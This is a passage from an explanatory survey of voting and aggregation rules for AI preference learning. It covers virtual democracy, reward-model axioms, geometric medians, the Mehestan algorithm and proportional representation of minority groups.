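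To give everybody a ballot, the researchers estimated each user's interests from the topic experts the user followed, and each hashtag's topic from the experts who used it. They then ranked the hashtags for each user by how well the topics matched the user's interests, placing any hashtags the user had used at the top. For readers of the Norwegian newspaper *Adresseavisen*, the researchers turned reading times into ratings from 1 to 5 and predicted the missing ratings from those of other readers.

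They counted the ballots by single transferable vote. To fill K places from n ballots, a candidate needs a quota of n/(K+1) votes, rounded down, plus one. Candidates who reach the quota win, and their surplus votes pass to the next choices on those ballots. If nobody reaches it, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those votes move on. The study's example has 100 voters, two places and a quota of 34. Five items receive 30, 9, 20, 19 and 22 first-choice votes. Under plurality voting, the first and fifth items would win, although 78 voters put the fifth one last. Under single transferable vote:

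1. Item 2 drops out, and its 9 votes go to item 1, which wins with 39.
2. Item 1's 5 surplus votes go to item 4, which now has 24.
3. Item 3 drops out with 20 votes. They go to item 4, which wins with 44.

In the Twitter experiment, the researchers inferred ballots for a random sample of 300,000 users over the 1,000 fastest-rising hashtags in each interval. They called a user satisfied if at least one of the user's ten favourite hashtags made the list, and counted a hashtag as disliked if it fell in the bottom tenth of a user's ranking.

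| Method | Users satisfied | Users who dislike an average selected hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| Count every use of a hashtag | under 50% | 25% |
| One vote per active user, plurality | under 50% | about 5% |
| Twitter's own trending topics | under 50% | about 5% |
| Inferred ballots for everybody, plurality | over 70% | almost none |
| Inferred ballots for everybody, single transferable vote | over 70% | almost none |

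The first two methods sometimes selected extremist or spam hashtags that more than 90% of users disliked, but neither method with inferred ballots did. In the table, methods with and without inferred ballots differ greatly, while plurality and single transferable vote differ little on these two measures. However, single transferable vote selected the hashtags whose users were demographically closest to Twitter's U.S. population.

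These results are less decisive than they look, because the researchers measured satisfaction and dislike using the same inferred rankings that served as ballots, which favors methods that take those rankings as input. In the one direct check on Twitter, ten volunteers ranked ten hashtags in each of 15 intervals. The inferred rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 with the volunteers' own, where 1 means an identical order. The reported correlation for random orderings is 0.32, which is odd because it should average about zero. The volunteers were also active Twitter users, so the check provides little evidence about the silent majority whose ballots depend entirely on inference.

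### Virtual democracy

Other researchers had already proposed letting models of people vote on their behalf. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* was the first large attempt, and it has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of options.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences from their comparisons.
3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a new dilemma arises, use the summary model to predict how the population would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

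The system is meant for dilemmas that remain after every technical and legal solution has failed. The Moral Machine data contained 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 per person, which is fewer than the few dozen suggested in the paper. That is little evidence for predicting how each person would vote on every possible crash.

The summary model gives each option an average score and adds random noise to represent variation among voters. The paper proves that the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first under every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. A rule is monotonic if moving a winner up some ballots never makes it lose. The proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Option X swap-dominates Y if every ranking with X above Y is at least as common as the same ranking with X and Y exchanged. Under the summary model, an option swap-dominates any option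 with a lower average score.

Real voters may not produce such agreement. In the 23-voter election, no option swap-dominates another, and the rules produce three different winners. Averaging the individual models removes these conflicts, so the important decision comes before any voting rule is applied. Giving each person one ballot then amounts to giving each person one vector in an average, where longer vectors have more influence, the problem described in the first section.

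*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) also objects that the Moral Machine website began as a way to describe how people judge such dilemmas, and that some of the same researchers only later proposed using its data to automate decisions. Their proposal treated visitors' survey answers as votes.

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, kept the individual models and let them vote on each decision. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation receives each food donation. Lee and colleagues described the system in a separate paper that year. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, and each made roughly 100 comparisons between possible recipients. The comparisons showed the type of donation and seven features of each recipient, such as its distance from the donor and when it last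 received a donation. The learned models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly and could rank hundreds of recipients for every voter.

With separate ballots, the choice of voting rule matters again. Because the ballots are predictions, Kahng and colleagues looked for a rule whose result would hold despite prediction errors. They assumed that each predicted ranking varies randomly around the voter's true ranking, and that a ranking's probability falls by a constant factor for every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. They proved that if one option's average Borda score exceeds another's by a moderate margin, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

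Rules that follow pairwise majorities lack this protection. Kahng and colleagues constructed an election with significant margins between the options in which every such rule was likely to reverse a pair. Pooled training with free scores also produces the Borda order when everybody compares every pair, so the result for Borda gives some support to that method too. That result assumes that the errors for different voters are independent, so adding voters won't help if every model omits the same relevant feature.

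Researchers have made similar proposals in other fields. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists priorities in kidney exchange, help with judicial deliberation and, more controversially, governments that use AI to improve their legitimacy. In the kidney work, Freedman and colleagues fitted weights to 289 online workers' comparisons of eight types of patient, rather than holding a vote, and used the weights to break ties between plans that matched equally many patients. *A Voting-Based System* criticises this use of the weights, because people preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much.

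### Equal ballots with a limited reward model

Virtual democracy can hold a vote whenever it has a short list of options, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen yet, so it must work from their features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model restricted in this way can contradict even a unanimous vote. The paper assumes that every participant ranks the options by a scoring vector and that the fitted model must also use a single scoring vector.

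Their counterexample has three options and a near-copy of each. The version below adds numbers for the Bradley–Terry loss. Two thirds of the participants have the scoring vector (1, 1), and one third have (−1, 0). Everybody compares all 15 pairs, so the ballots are complete and equal in size.

| Option | Features | Score for two thirds | Score for one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (40, 20) | 60 | −40 | 0.94 |
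| P′ | (39, 20) | 59 | −39 | 0.92 |
| Q | (20, 20) | 40 | −20 | 0.53 |
| Q′ | (19, 20) | 39 | −19 | 0.51 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −0.007 |

Every participant prefers R′ to R, but the best-fitting vector, about (0.020, 0.006), ranks R above R′. The two groups disagree about the other 14 pairs, most of which differ strongly in the first feature, so the fit gives that feature about three times as much weight as the second. R′ is slightly worse on the first feature and slightly better on the second, so its score is below zero. If each option had its own free score, the fit would follow the Borda count and rank R′ above R.

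The example also breaks a second condition, pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires the result to match a ranking if a majority agrees with it on every pair and some scoring vector can produce it. The larger group's ranking meets both requirements, but the fitted model doesn't return it. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures occur for a wide class of loss functions, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common one wouldn't solve the problem. However, the error in the table is tiny, and their proof also relies on near-copies. The proof shows that a unanimous preference can lose, but it doesn't show that this happens when the preference is large.

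Fitting the model to the majority verdict on each pair restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto efficiency in this linear setting. Their solution builds on the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. It is limited to rankings that some scoring vector can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the option with the highest possible Copeland score first, then fills each later place in the same way.

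This rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and majority consistency, and a computer can run it in a reasonable time by solving a series of small linear programs. In the example, it returns the larger group's ranking exactly. The developers need to know which option the majority prefers in every pair and which pairs are unanimous, although they can estimate both from samples. The guarantees cover only the options on the list, and the method would replace the usual training step instead of adjusting it.

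Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, look for a remedy that keeps ordinary training. They first show that a more flexible reward model is not enough. Even with only three voters, Pareto efficiency can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when their parameters are suitably limited. Their constructions use more options as the model becomes more flexible, so they show that every such model fails on some data set, but not that a large model fails on typical data.

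Changing the comparisons works better. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one option's features to the other's. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model satisfies Pareto efficiency if the arrows all have the same length and cover every direction evenly, and at least two voters have different directions of preference. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted vector and its angle to that voter's own vector. If the fitted vector contradicted a unanimous preference, turning it towards the direction everybody likes, without changing its length, would bring it closer to every voter's vector. Everybody's loss would fall, so the original vector couldn't have been the best fit.

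Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling. In the table, the arrow from R to P is 20 times as long as the arrow from R to R′, and rescaling all 15 arrows to the same length is enough to put R′ above R. Equal lengths don't guarantee this in general. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons, since a reward model's features can have thousands of dimensions.

Majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that developers should want it in that case. With two groups of voters, majority consistency would require the model to switch completely from one group's vector to the other's when the first group's support falls from 51% to 49%. Many people would prefer a compromise that shifts gradually with each group's support.

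They also doubt that Pareto efficiency matters much for large crowds, who rarely agree unanimously on anything. Their main application treats a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. An answer that is better on every principle should then get the higher score. That is a sensible requirement for a reward model, but it concerns equal treatment of principles, and the people affected by the system no longer have ballots.

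## Giving every person the same pull on the result

Participants sometimes report a point instead of a ranking, such as a rating for a video, a split of a budget or a scoring vector. Averaging one such report per person doesn't equalise influence, as the self-driving car example showed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' "unit force" principle equalises it by giving every participant's pull on the result the same strength.

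### Squared distances and plain distances

If five people report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the mean is 20 and the median is 0. Both rules minimise a sum of penalties, one per person, and differ only in how the penalty grows with the distance between that person's report and the result.

The mean is the value z that minimises the sum of |z − x(i)|², where x(i) is participant i's report. As z moves, participant i's penalty changes at a rate of 2|z − x(i)|, so a participant twice as far from z pulls twice as hard. If four people report 0 and a fifth reports 100, the mean is 20. At that point, each of the four pulls with strength 40, and the fifth pulls back with strength 160, which balances them. By reporting 1,000, the fifth person could move the mean to 200. A participant who knows the other reports can produce any mean. To get 50 here, the fifth person would report 250.

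The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances |z − x(i)|, without squaring them. Each person's penalty therefore grows at a rate of 1, however far the result is from their report. If four people report 0 and one reports 100, then at any point between the two, the four pull down with a total strength of 4 and the fifth pulls up with a strength of 1, so the result moves down to 0. It stays there because each person whose report equals the result can resist a pull of strength up to 1. The result would still be 0 if the fifth person reported 1,000 instead of 100.

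For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several features, each person's pull is an arrow of length one, and the result is the point where the arrows cancel out. A physical version uses a table with a hole drilled at each report. A string runs through each hole with the same weight hanging below, and a knot joins all the strings on top. Without friction, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median. There is only one such point unless the reports all lie on a line and are even in number, in which case any point between the two middle reports is a geometric median. No general formula exists, but a computer can find the point by reducing the sum of distances in small steps, because that sum has no false minima.

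In the self-driving car example, participant one could make the car save three pedestrians instead of four passengers by lengthening their scoring vector from (2, 1) to (20, 10). The table below adds a third participant with the vector (1, 1), and participant two still reports (1, 2).

| Participant one's report | Rule | Result | Score for pedestrians | Score for passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
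| (2, 1) | Mean | (1.33, 1.33) | 4.00 | 5.33 |
| (2, 1) | Geometric median | (1.21, 1.21) | 3.63 | 4.85 |
| (20, 10) | Mean | (7.33, 4.33) | 22.00 | 17.33 |
| (20, 10) | Geometric median | (1.11, 1.92) | 3.33 | 7.67 |

The longer vector switches the decision to the pedestrians under the mean, but it backfires under the geometric median. This is because the arrow from (1.21, 1.21) to (2, 1) points towards more weight on pedestrians and slightly less on passengers, while the arrow to (20, 10) points towards more weight on both. Other misreports can still succeed under the geometric median, and a later section covers how much people can gain from them.

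### What the geometric median guarantees

The geometric median is anonymous, because a sum of distances doesn't depend on the order of the reports. It also lies inside the smallest convex region that contains all the reports. At any point outside that region, all the arrows would point back towards the region, so they couldn't cancel. The geometric median is also at most one standard deviation from the mean, if the variance is summed over all the features. In the five-person example, the distance is 20 and the standard deviation is 40.

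The geometric median's best-known advantage is that no minority can move it arbitrarily far, even by colluding. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a 1989 proof of this by the statisticians Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw. Let g be the geometric median of the reports from T honest participants, let Δ be the distance from g to the farthest honest report, and let S be the number of colluders, with S < T.

1. Take a point z at a distance D from g, where D is greater than Δ. Seen from z, every honest report lies within an angle α of the direction to g, where sin α = Δ/D.
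2. The honest participants therefore pull z towards g with a total strength of at least T × √(1 − Δ²/D²).
3. The colluders can pull the other way with a total strength of at most S.
4. If the honest pull is stronger, z can't be the result. This happens whenever D is greater than Δ / √(1 − S²/T²).

If 30 of 100 participants collude, the result stays within 1.11 Δ of the honest participants' geometric median. The limit is 1.34 Δ for 40 colluders and 3.61 Δ for 49. These limits are tight only when the honest participants broadly agree, because Δ depends on the most remote honest participant.

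The rule also treats a sincere minority the same way as a conspiracy. If at least half of the participants report the same point, the result is that point, because the others' combined pull can't exceed theirs. In the ten-person example, if A and B are two points, the geometric median is A, as under majority rule. The mean would lie four tenths of the way from A to B. Whether that compromise is better depends on whether a point between A and B makes sense.

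### A characterisation for three people

*Spatial implementation* (Brady and Chambers, 2015) assumes that everybody prefers results nearer to their own point. It identifies a set of axioms for which the geometric median is the smallest rule, meaning that any other rule satisfying the axioms also returns the geometric median, possibly along with other points. It also shows that the geometric median is Nash implementable. A designer who doesn't know people's preferences can set up a game whose equilibria give exactly the results that the rule selects.

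For three participants, the same two economists proved a sharper result, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite. The geometric median is then the only rule with all of these properties:

- Anonymity, as in May's theorem.
- Neutrality: shifting, rotating or mirroring all the reports does the same to the result.
- Maskin monotonicity: suppose the rule chooses z, and people's preferences then change, but nobody prefers an option to z that they didn't prefer to z before. The rule still chooses z.

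The points that a participant prefers to z form a disc around the participant's own point, with z on its edge. When the participant's point moves, the new disc fits inside the old one only if the point moves straight towards z. So the third condition requires the result to stay at z when people move straight towards it. The geometric median satisfies this because such a move doesn't change the direction of anybody's arrow. The mean fails the condition because a participant's pull on it weakens as they move closer.

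When the three reports form a triangle with no angle above 120°, a short argument shows why no other rule qualifies.

1. Let g be the geometric median. Three arrows of length one cancel only if they point a third of a turn apart.
2. Push the three reports outwards along their arrows until they are equally far from g. They now form an equilateral triangle with g at its centre.
3. Rotate this triangle about g by a third of a turn. The reports have only changed owners, so by anonymity the result stays the same. By neutrality, it must also rotate with the triangle. Only g satisfies both requirements, so the rule chooses g.
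4. Move the reports straight back to their original places. By Maskin monotonicity, the rule still chooses g.

In a triangle with a wider angle, the geometric median is the report at the widest corner, and this case needs a separate argument. All three conditions are necessary, since the mean violates only Maskin monotonicity, a dictatorship violates only anonymity, and taking the median of each feature separately violates only neutrality. The result resembles May's theorem, but it covers just three people, so it is weaker support for using the rule on a large crowd.

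### What counts as an equal pull

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that this rule also gives every participant a unit force, if a pull is measured by its largest component instead of its overall length. A person who disagrees with the result on two features then pulls with full strength on both, whereas under the geometric median they must divide one unit of pull between them. Both versions seem defensible, so the principle of equal pull isn't enough on its own to choose a rule.

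The choice between the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can matter a great deal. Suppose three people are dividing a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend everything on a different one. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three want to spend nothing on any given project, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and no project gets any money. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget. It always spends the whole budget when every report does, because it is a weighted average of the reports.

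The mean also gives equal thirds here, but the two rules differ once support is uneven. If a fourth person joins in favour of the first project, the mean gives that project half the budget and the geometric median gives it the whole budget, so equal pull does not guarantee that funding is proportional to support. At (1, 0, 0), the two people who want the other projects pull in different directions, so their combined pull is about 1.73, which is less than the pull of 2 that the first project's two supporters can resist.

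The coordinate-wise median also depends on the axes developers choose. For the reports (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), it is (1, 1). If the developers record the sum and the difference of the two features instead, the medians are 3 and 0, which correspond to (1.5, 1.5). The geometric median is about (1.21, 1.21) either way.

However, the geometric median depends on the units. The reports (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) balance at (0, 0). Measuring the second feature in smaller units could change the last two reports to (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). Their arrows from (0, 0) are then steeper, and their combined pull to the left falls from 1 to 0.89. The first participant still pulls to the right with strength 1, so the result moves right, although nobody's opinion has changed. The mean doesn't have this problem. Developers who use the geometric median need a reason for their choice of units,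 because that choice affects how much each feature counts.

### When an item has few ratings

In the examples so far, everybody reports on the same question, but on a site with millions of videos, most people never rate most of them. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) examines how to score items when each person rates only some of them. If only one person has rated a video, the mean and the median both equal that person's rating, so that person alone decides the score.

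Collecting more ratings doesn't always limit how far one person can move the result. Suppose 1,000 people rate an item 0 and another 1,000 rate it 10, and the rule settles ties by taking the median closest to zero. One more rating of 10 moves the median from 0 to 10. Each person still pulls with strength one, but how far that pull moves the result depends on the pulls against it.

Allouah and colleagues therefore limit each participant's effect directly. A rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if deleting everything one participant submitted changes each item's score by at most L. A group of F participants can then change a score by at most F × L. Unlike the geometric median's protection against collusion, this limit doesn't require an honest majority, which matters because dishonest participants may be the only people who have rated an item. The limit also helps with privacy, since adding random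 noise in proportion to L can hide whether a given person took part.

The ordinary median needs only one extra term to meet this condition. The quadratically regularised median is the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + sum over the ratings of |z − rating|.

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the score towards zero with strength z/L. Each participant still pulls with strength one. If z doesn't coincide with anybody's rating, the forces balance when

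z = L × (number of ratings above z − number of ratings below z).

If z equals a rating, each person who gave that rating can offset up to one unit of the difference. Suppose L = 0.1 and everybody who rates an item gives it a 5.

| People who rate the item 5 | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 |

Resilience follows from the slope of the sum, which is zero at the minimum. Adding one participant changes the slope by at most 1 at any point, while the spring makes the slope rise by at least 1/L for each unit that z increases, so moving z by at most L brings the slope back to zero. In the example with 2,000 ratings and L = 0.1, the extra rating moves the score from 0 to 0.1 instead of to 10. As L grows without limit, the spring disappears and the rule becomes the ordinary median.

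This protection has two drawbacks. First, zero becomes a privileged score. Adding 3 to every rating doesn't add 3 to the result, so developers have to decide what score an unrated item deserves. Second, when an item has few ratings, its score reflects how many people rated it as well as how much they liked it. With L = 0.1, an item that 20 people rate 5 scores 2, while an item that 30 people rate 4 scores 3. Popular items therefore regain some of the advantage that equal weighting was supposed to remove.

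The limit applies to scores, not ranks, so one participant can still decide which of two items comes first if the items' scores are nearly equal.

### Why people's scales need joint correction

People also use rating scales differently, as the PRISM participants did. This is harder to correct when people rate different items. Allouah and colleagues give the example of scientific peer review, where some reviewers mostly see good papers. Their method treats a person's opinion as unchanged if all their ratings are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. For example, doubling every rating or adding 3 to each one makes no difference.

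A common correction rescales each person's ratings separately so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This works if everybody rates everything, but it can fail badly otherwise. In an example adapted from the paper, there are 300 items, and everybody agrees that item k deserves a score of k. Each person rates items 1 and 2 and one other item. After rescaling, item 1 gets 0 and the other item gets 1, whichever item it is, so items 3 and 300 end up with the same score.

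The missing information can still be recovered, but only by comparing different people's ratings. The rescaled gap between items 1 and 2 is 0.5 for people who rated item 3 and about 0.003 for people who rated item 300. Both groups judged the same two items, so the second group's scale needs stretching by a factor of about 150 relative to the first group's.

Allouah and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a method rescales each person's ratings without using anyone else's and then combines them item by item, it can't reliably recover even unanimous preferences, under mild conditions such as treating all items alike. In their construction, the correlation between the result and the true scores falls to zero as the numbers of items and participants grow.

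Joint correction creates a new risk, however, because each person's ratings now affect how the system reads other people's. A dishonest participant could choose ratings that shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent seems almost indifferent. The correction therefore also has to limit each person's influence.

### The Mehestan algorithm

Allouah and colleagues call their solution Mehestan, after one of the earliest proto-parliaments in Asia. It has four steps:

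1. Rescale each participant's ratings to run from 0 to 1.
2. Find a stretching factor for each participant n. Every participant m who shares at least two items with n, which each of them rated differently, proposes a factor. The proposal is the average, over such pairs of items, of m's gap divided by n's gap. The algorithm combines the proposals with a capped mean.
3. Find a shift for each participant in the same way. Participant m proposes the average difference between m's stretched ratings and n's on the items they share, and the algorithm again combines the proposals with a capped mean.
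4. Stretch and shift everybody's ratings, then score each item by the regularised median.

The capped mean starts from the regularised median of the proposals, moves any proposal beyond a maximum distance from it back to that distance, and averages the results. The maximum distance is L/4 times the number of proposals. With few participants, the cap is tight and an outlier has little effect. As more people take part, the cap widens until the procedure gives the ordinary mean. Mehestan uses L/7 in place of L for all its capped means and medians so that one person's total influence through the stretches, the shifts and the final scores is at most L.

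A small example from the paper has four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the participants rate the first three items, and the other half rate the last three. The final column applies when enough people take part for the caps to have no effect.

| Item | True score | First half's rating | Second half's rating | First half after step 1 | Second half after step 1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
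| 1 | −2 | −3 | none | 0 | none | −0.17 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 6 | none | 1 | 1.17 |

After step 1, both halves have a gap of 0.67 between items 2 and 3, so every stretching factor is 1. The second half's ratings of the shared items are 0.33 lower than the first half's. For each person in the first half, members of the second half therefore propose a shift of −0.33 and members of the first half propose 0, which averages to −0.17. People in the second half get a shift of +0.17. The two halves now agree on both shared items, and the gaps between the final scores are proportional to the true gaps.

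Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient and that it satisfies a property they call sparse unanimity. Suppose that everybody has the same underlying preferences, that every two participants share at least two items which each of them rated differently, and that every item has enough ratings. The final scores then equal the true scores, up to one common stretch and shift. A sufficient number of ratings per item is

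(8 / L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest non-zero gap)².

In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 the formula requires 1,280 ratings per item. Halving L halves the limit on any one person's influence but doubles the number of ratings required. It is an open question whether every method has this requirement or only Mehestan does.

### Tests on simulated ratings

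Allouah and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with 150 honest participants and 300 items. The true scores came from a normal distribution, and each honest participant reported them with a random stretch and shift. Participants had up to a 20% chance of rating a given item, depending on the setting. To make the gaps in the data uneven, the researchers also deleted ratings of the best fifth of items for half of the participants and ratings of the worst fifth for the other half. They measured the correlation between the algorithm's results and the true scores over 20 runs per setting.

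Without dishonest participants, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once people rated enough items. The median of separately rescaled ratings did not, even at the highest participation rates, and the median of raw ratings did even worse. When people rated very few items, however, Mehestan did worse than separate rescaling, probably because too few participants had items in common. Mehestan's advantage was larger when a few true scores were extreme, because rescaling each person's ratings separately squeezes the others together when one item is extreme.

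A second test included dishonest participants who all submitted the same random ratings for all 300 items. Honest participants rated only about 8% of the items, or 24 each, so dishonest participants supplied roughly two thirds of the ratings when they made up 14% of the group. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood this attack better than Mehestan with no limit on individual influence, which did poorly. Without an attack, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

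These results are encouraging because they go far beyond what the theorem covers. With 300 normally distributed scores, the smallest gap is so small that the formula would require about a trillion ratings per item. But the honest participants all agreed with each other, so the tests don't show how the algorithm treats people who want different things, the situation equal pull is meant for. The attackers also submitted random ratings instead of looking for the most damaging ones.

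### Changes for a working system

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) adapts Mehestan for Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos. Mehestan goes through every pair of items for every pair of participants, which was too slow for frequent updates on the platform's four-core server. It also needs more activity than most volunteers provide. The adapted version computes a common scale from only the 100 most active participants with a sufficient trust score, then fits everyone else's scale to theirs. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it gives the most active people influence over the common scale that others don't have.

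Hoang and colleagues made three other changes. They skip the first step, because Tournesol's comparisons already have a limited range. They use a regularised median instead of a plain average to estimate the stretch between two participants. They also track how uncertain each person's scores are. A person pulls with full strength only when the result is further from their score than the margin of error, so the unit force becomes a maximum instead of a fixed amount.

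### Limited influence and majority views

Sparse unanimity is a modest requirement, since it applies only when everybody agrees. A stronger requirement would be recovering any preference that a majority of sufficiently active participants share. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz resilient algorithm can guarantee this.

A simple case shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose 501 people rate item A above item B and 500 rate B above A, and the rule must put the majority's choice ahead by at least one point. If two of A's supporters leave, B has the majority, so the gap between the scores must change by at least two points. But two departures can change each item's score by at most 2L, and the gap by at most 4L, so L must be at least 0.5, and no such rule can exist with L = 0.1.

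This argument relies on the required lead of one point. A rule could avoid the contradiction by letting the two scores come closer together as the vote becomes more even, so that the order changes while the scores barely move. The conjecture is that even such a rule could not recover majority preferences in general.

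## Giving every group its share of the decisions

If 501 people rank A above B and 500 rank B above A, a rule that recovers majority views puts A first. That is hard to object to for a single decision, but a recommendation service or a language model makes millions. If the same 501 people form the majority on all of them, they win every time and the other 500 never do, even though everyone has an equal vote. Supporters of proportionality conclude that designers should measure equality over the decisions a rule makes. A rule is proportional in this sense if a group that makes up some fraction of the participants gets its way on at least that fraction of the decisions.

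*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* illustrates the idea with five friends who choose one activity a week for five weeks. Three of them always want to see a film. The other two want to go to an amusement park in the first three weeks and disagree with each other after that. Majority voting picks a film every week. A schedule of park, film, park, film, film gives the three film-goers their choice in three weeks and the other two friends theirs in two.

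Real participants rarely come in fixed groups, so the paper's guarantees cover any set of people who agree in some of the rounds. If a set makes up a fraction p of the participants and agrees in b rounds, it deserves p × b rounds, rounded down. The two park-goers are 40% of the group and agree in three rounds, so they deserve one. A weaker guarantee requires that some member of the set approves the decision in that many rounds, possibly a different member each time. A stronger one requires a single member to approve the decision in that many rounds. Some algorithms meet the stronger guarantee if all the rounds are known in advance. When decisions arrive one at a time, an algorithm exists that meets the weaker guarantee, but in 2024 it was not known whether any could meet the stronger one.

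The paper's Moral Machine experiment suggests that ordinary training acts much like a rule that picks the option with the most votes each time. Individual visitors had made too few comparisons to learn from, so the researchers treated each country as one voter, with roughly 200 comparisons. A single model trained on equal numbers of responses from every country behaved much like such a rule. It produced more unequal satisfaction than proportional rules applied to separate country models, and only slightly higher average satisfaction.

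### What averaging gives a minority

Feffer and colleagues show that averaging people's scoring vectors gives a minority less than its share of the decisions, as a majority vote does, even though averaging looks more conciliatory. They consider two groups, each of whose members all have the same scoring vector of length one. The system ranks options by the average of the two groups' vectors, weighted by group size. They also assume that the difference between two random options' features is equally likely to point in any direction.

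Under this assumption, the share of pairs that two scoring vectors rank the same way is

1 − (angle between the vectors / 180°).

The line through the origin at right angles to a scoring vector divides the possible differences between two options. The vector favours the first option if the difference falls on one side of the line, and the second if it falls on the other. When the vector turns, the line turns by the same angle and sweeps out two opposite wedges. The original and turned vectors disagree only about differences in these wedges, which cover a fraction of all directions equal to the angle of the turn divided by 180°.

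For a minority of 30%, the average vector then gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Disputed pairs the minority wins | All pairs ranked as the minority would rank them |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 76% |
| 90° | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 13% | 27% |
| 170° | 4% | 10% |

The minority always gets less than 30% of the disputed pairs, and its share shrinks as its disagreement with the majority grows. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel out, and the remainder points close to the majority's direction. At exactly 180°, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the majority's vector, so the minority loses every pair.

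The last two columns measure different things. At 90°, the minority loses almost three quarters of the disputed pairs, but the system ranks 63% of all pairs as the minority would, because the groups agree on half of the pairs. Feffer and colleagues count only disputed pairs, which is the more demanding standard.

### When both groups misreport

The table assumes that both groups report their true vectors. Feffer and colleagues also model reporting as a game in which each group may report any vector of length one and wants the average to point as closely as possible in the direction of its true vector. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, neither group randomises its report, and neither can gain by changing its report alone. The majority wins all the disputed pairs in every such equilibrium.

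Suppose the majority's true vector points to 0° on a compass and the minority's points to 120°. If both groups report honestly, the average points to about 25°, and the minority wins 21% of the disputes. In equilibrium, the minority reports 90°, where its sideways pull is strongest, and the majority reports −25°. These sideways pulls cancel, so the average points to 0° and the minority wins none of the disputes.

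Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly on its own true vector. In any other outcome, the majority would gain by changing its report, so that outcome can't be an equilibrium.

An equilibrium doesn't always exist. If p is the minority's share, Feffer and colleagues prove that there is one only when the angle between the true vectors is less than

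180° − arcsin(p / (1 − p)).

The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. Beyond it, the minority can pull the average toward its own vector in either direction around the circle. When the majority changes its report to block one direction, the minority gains by switching to the other, so the reports never settle.

This game assumes that each group knows the other's size and report and can state any vector it likes, whereas annotators mostly answer one comparison at a time. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group wouldn't need to coordinate, but they would still need to know where the average points. The result about honest reports doesn't depend on these assumptions, so it is the stronger criticism of averaging. Switching to a median doesn't help, because with two uniform groups both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median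 return the majority's vector.

### Random dictatorship as the benchmark

Random dictatorship picks a participant at random and does what that person prefers, so each option's probability equals the share of participants who rank it first. On average, each group gets exactly its share of the decisions, which makes the rule a standard for measuring other rules.

If the system draws one participant at random and adopts that person's scoring vector for good, one group wins every later dispute, and the shares are fair only before the draw. If it draws afresh for each decision, each group's share of wins approaches its share of participants, but slowly. Over ten decisions, a 30% minority still has a 2.8% chance of winning none. Over 1,000 decisions, it wins between about 270 and 330 of them 95% of the time.

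Feffer and colleagues collect the standard complaints about letting one person, picked at random, decide for everyone. Gibbard, who proved that this rule is strategyproof, thought it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted in 1973 that one person's preferences should settle major decisions for everybody. People may also trust their colleagues' judgement more than a randomly chosen stranger's. Some of these complaints are weaker when the decisions are small and frequent, as with the order of items in a news feed.

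### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

Random dictatorship needs everybody's first choice, but developers of language models usually have only comparisons. With two options, a comparison reveals the first choice. With three or more, anonymous comparisons may not even reveal how many people like each option best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example with two populations:

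- In the first, a third of the people rank the options X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, X, Z, and a third rank them Z, X, Y.
- In the second, two thirds rank them X, Y, Z and one third rank them Z, Y, X.

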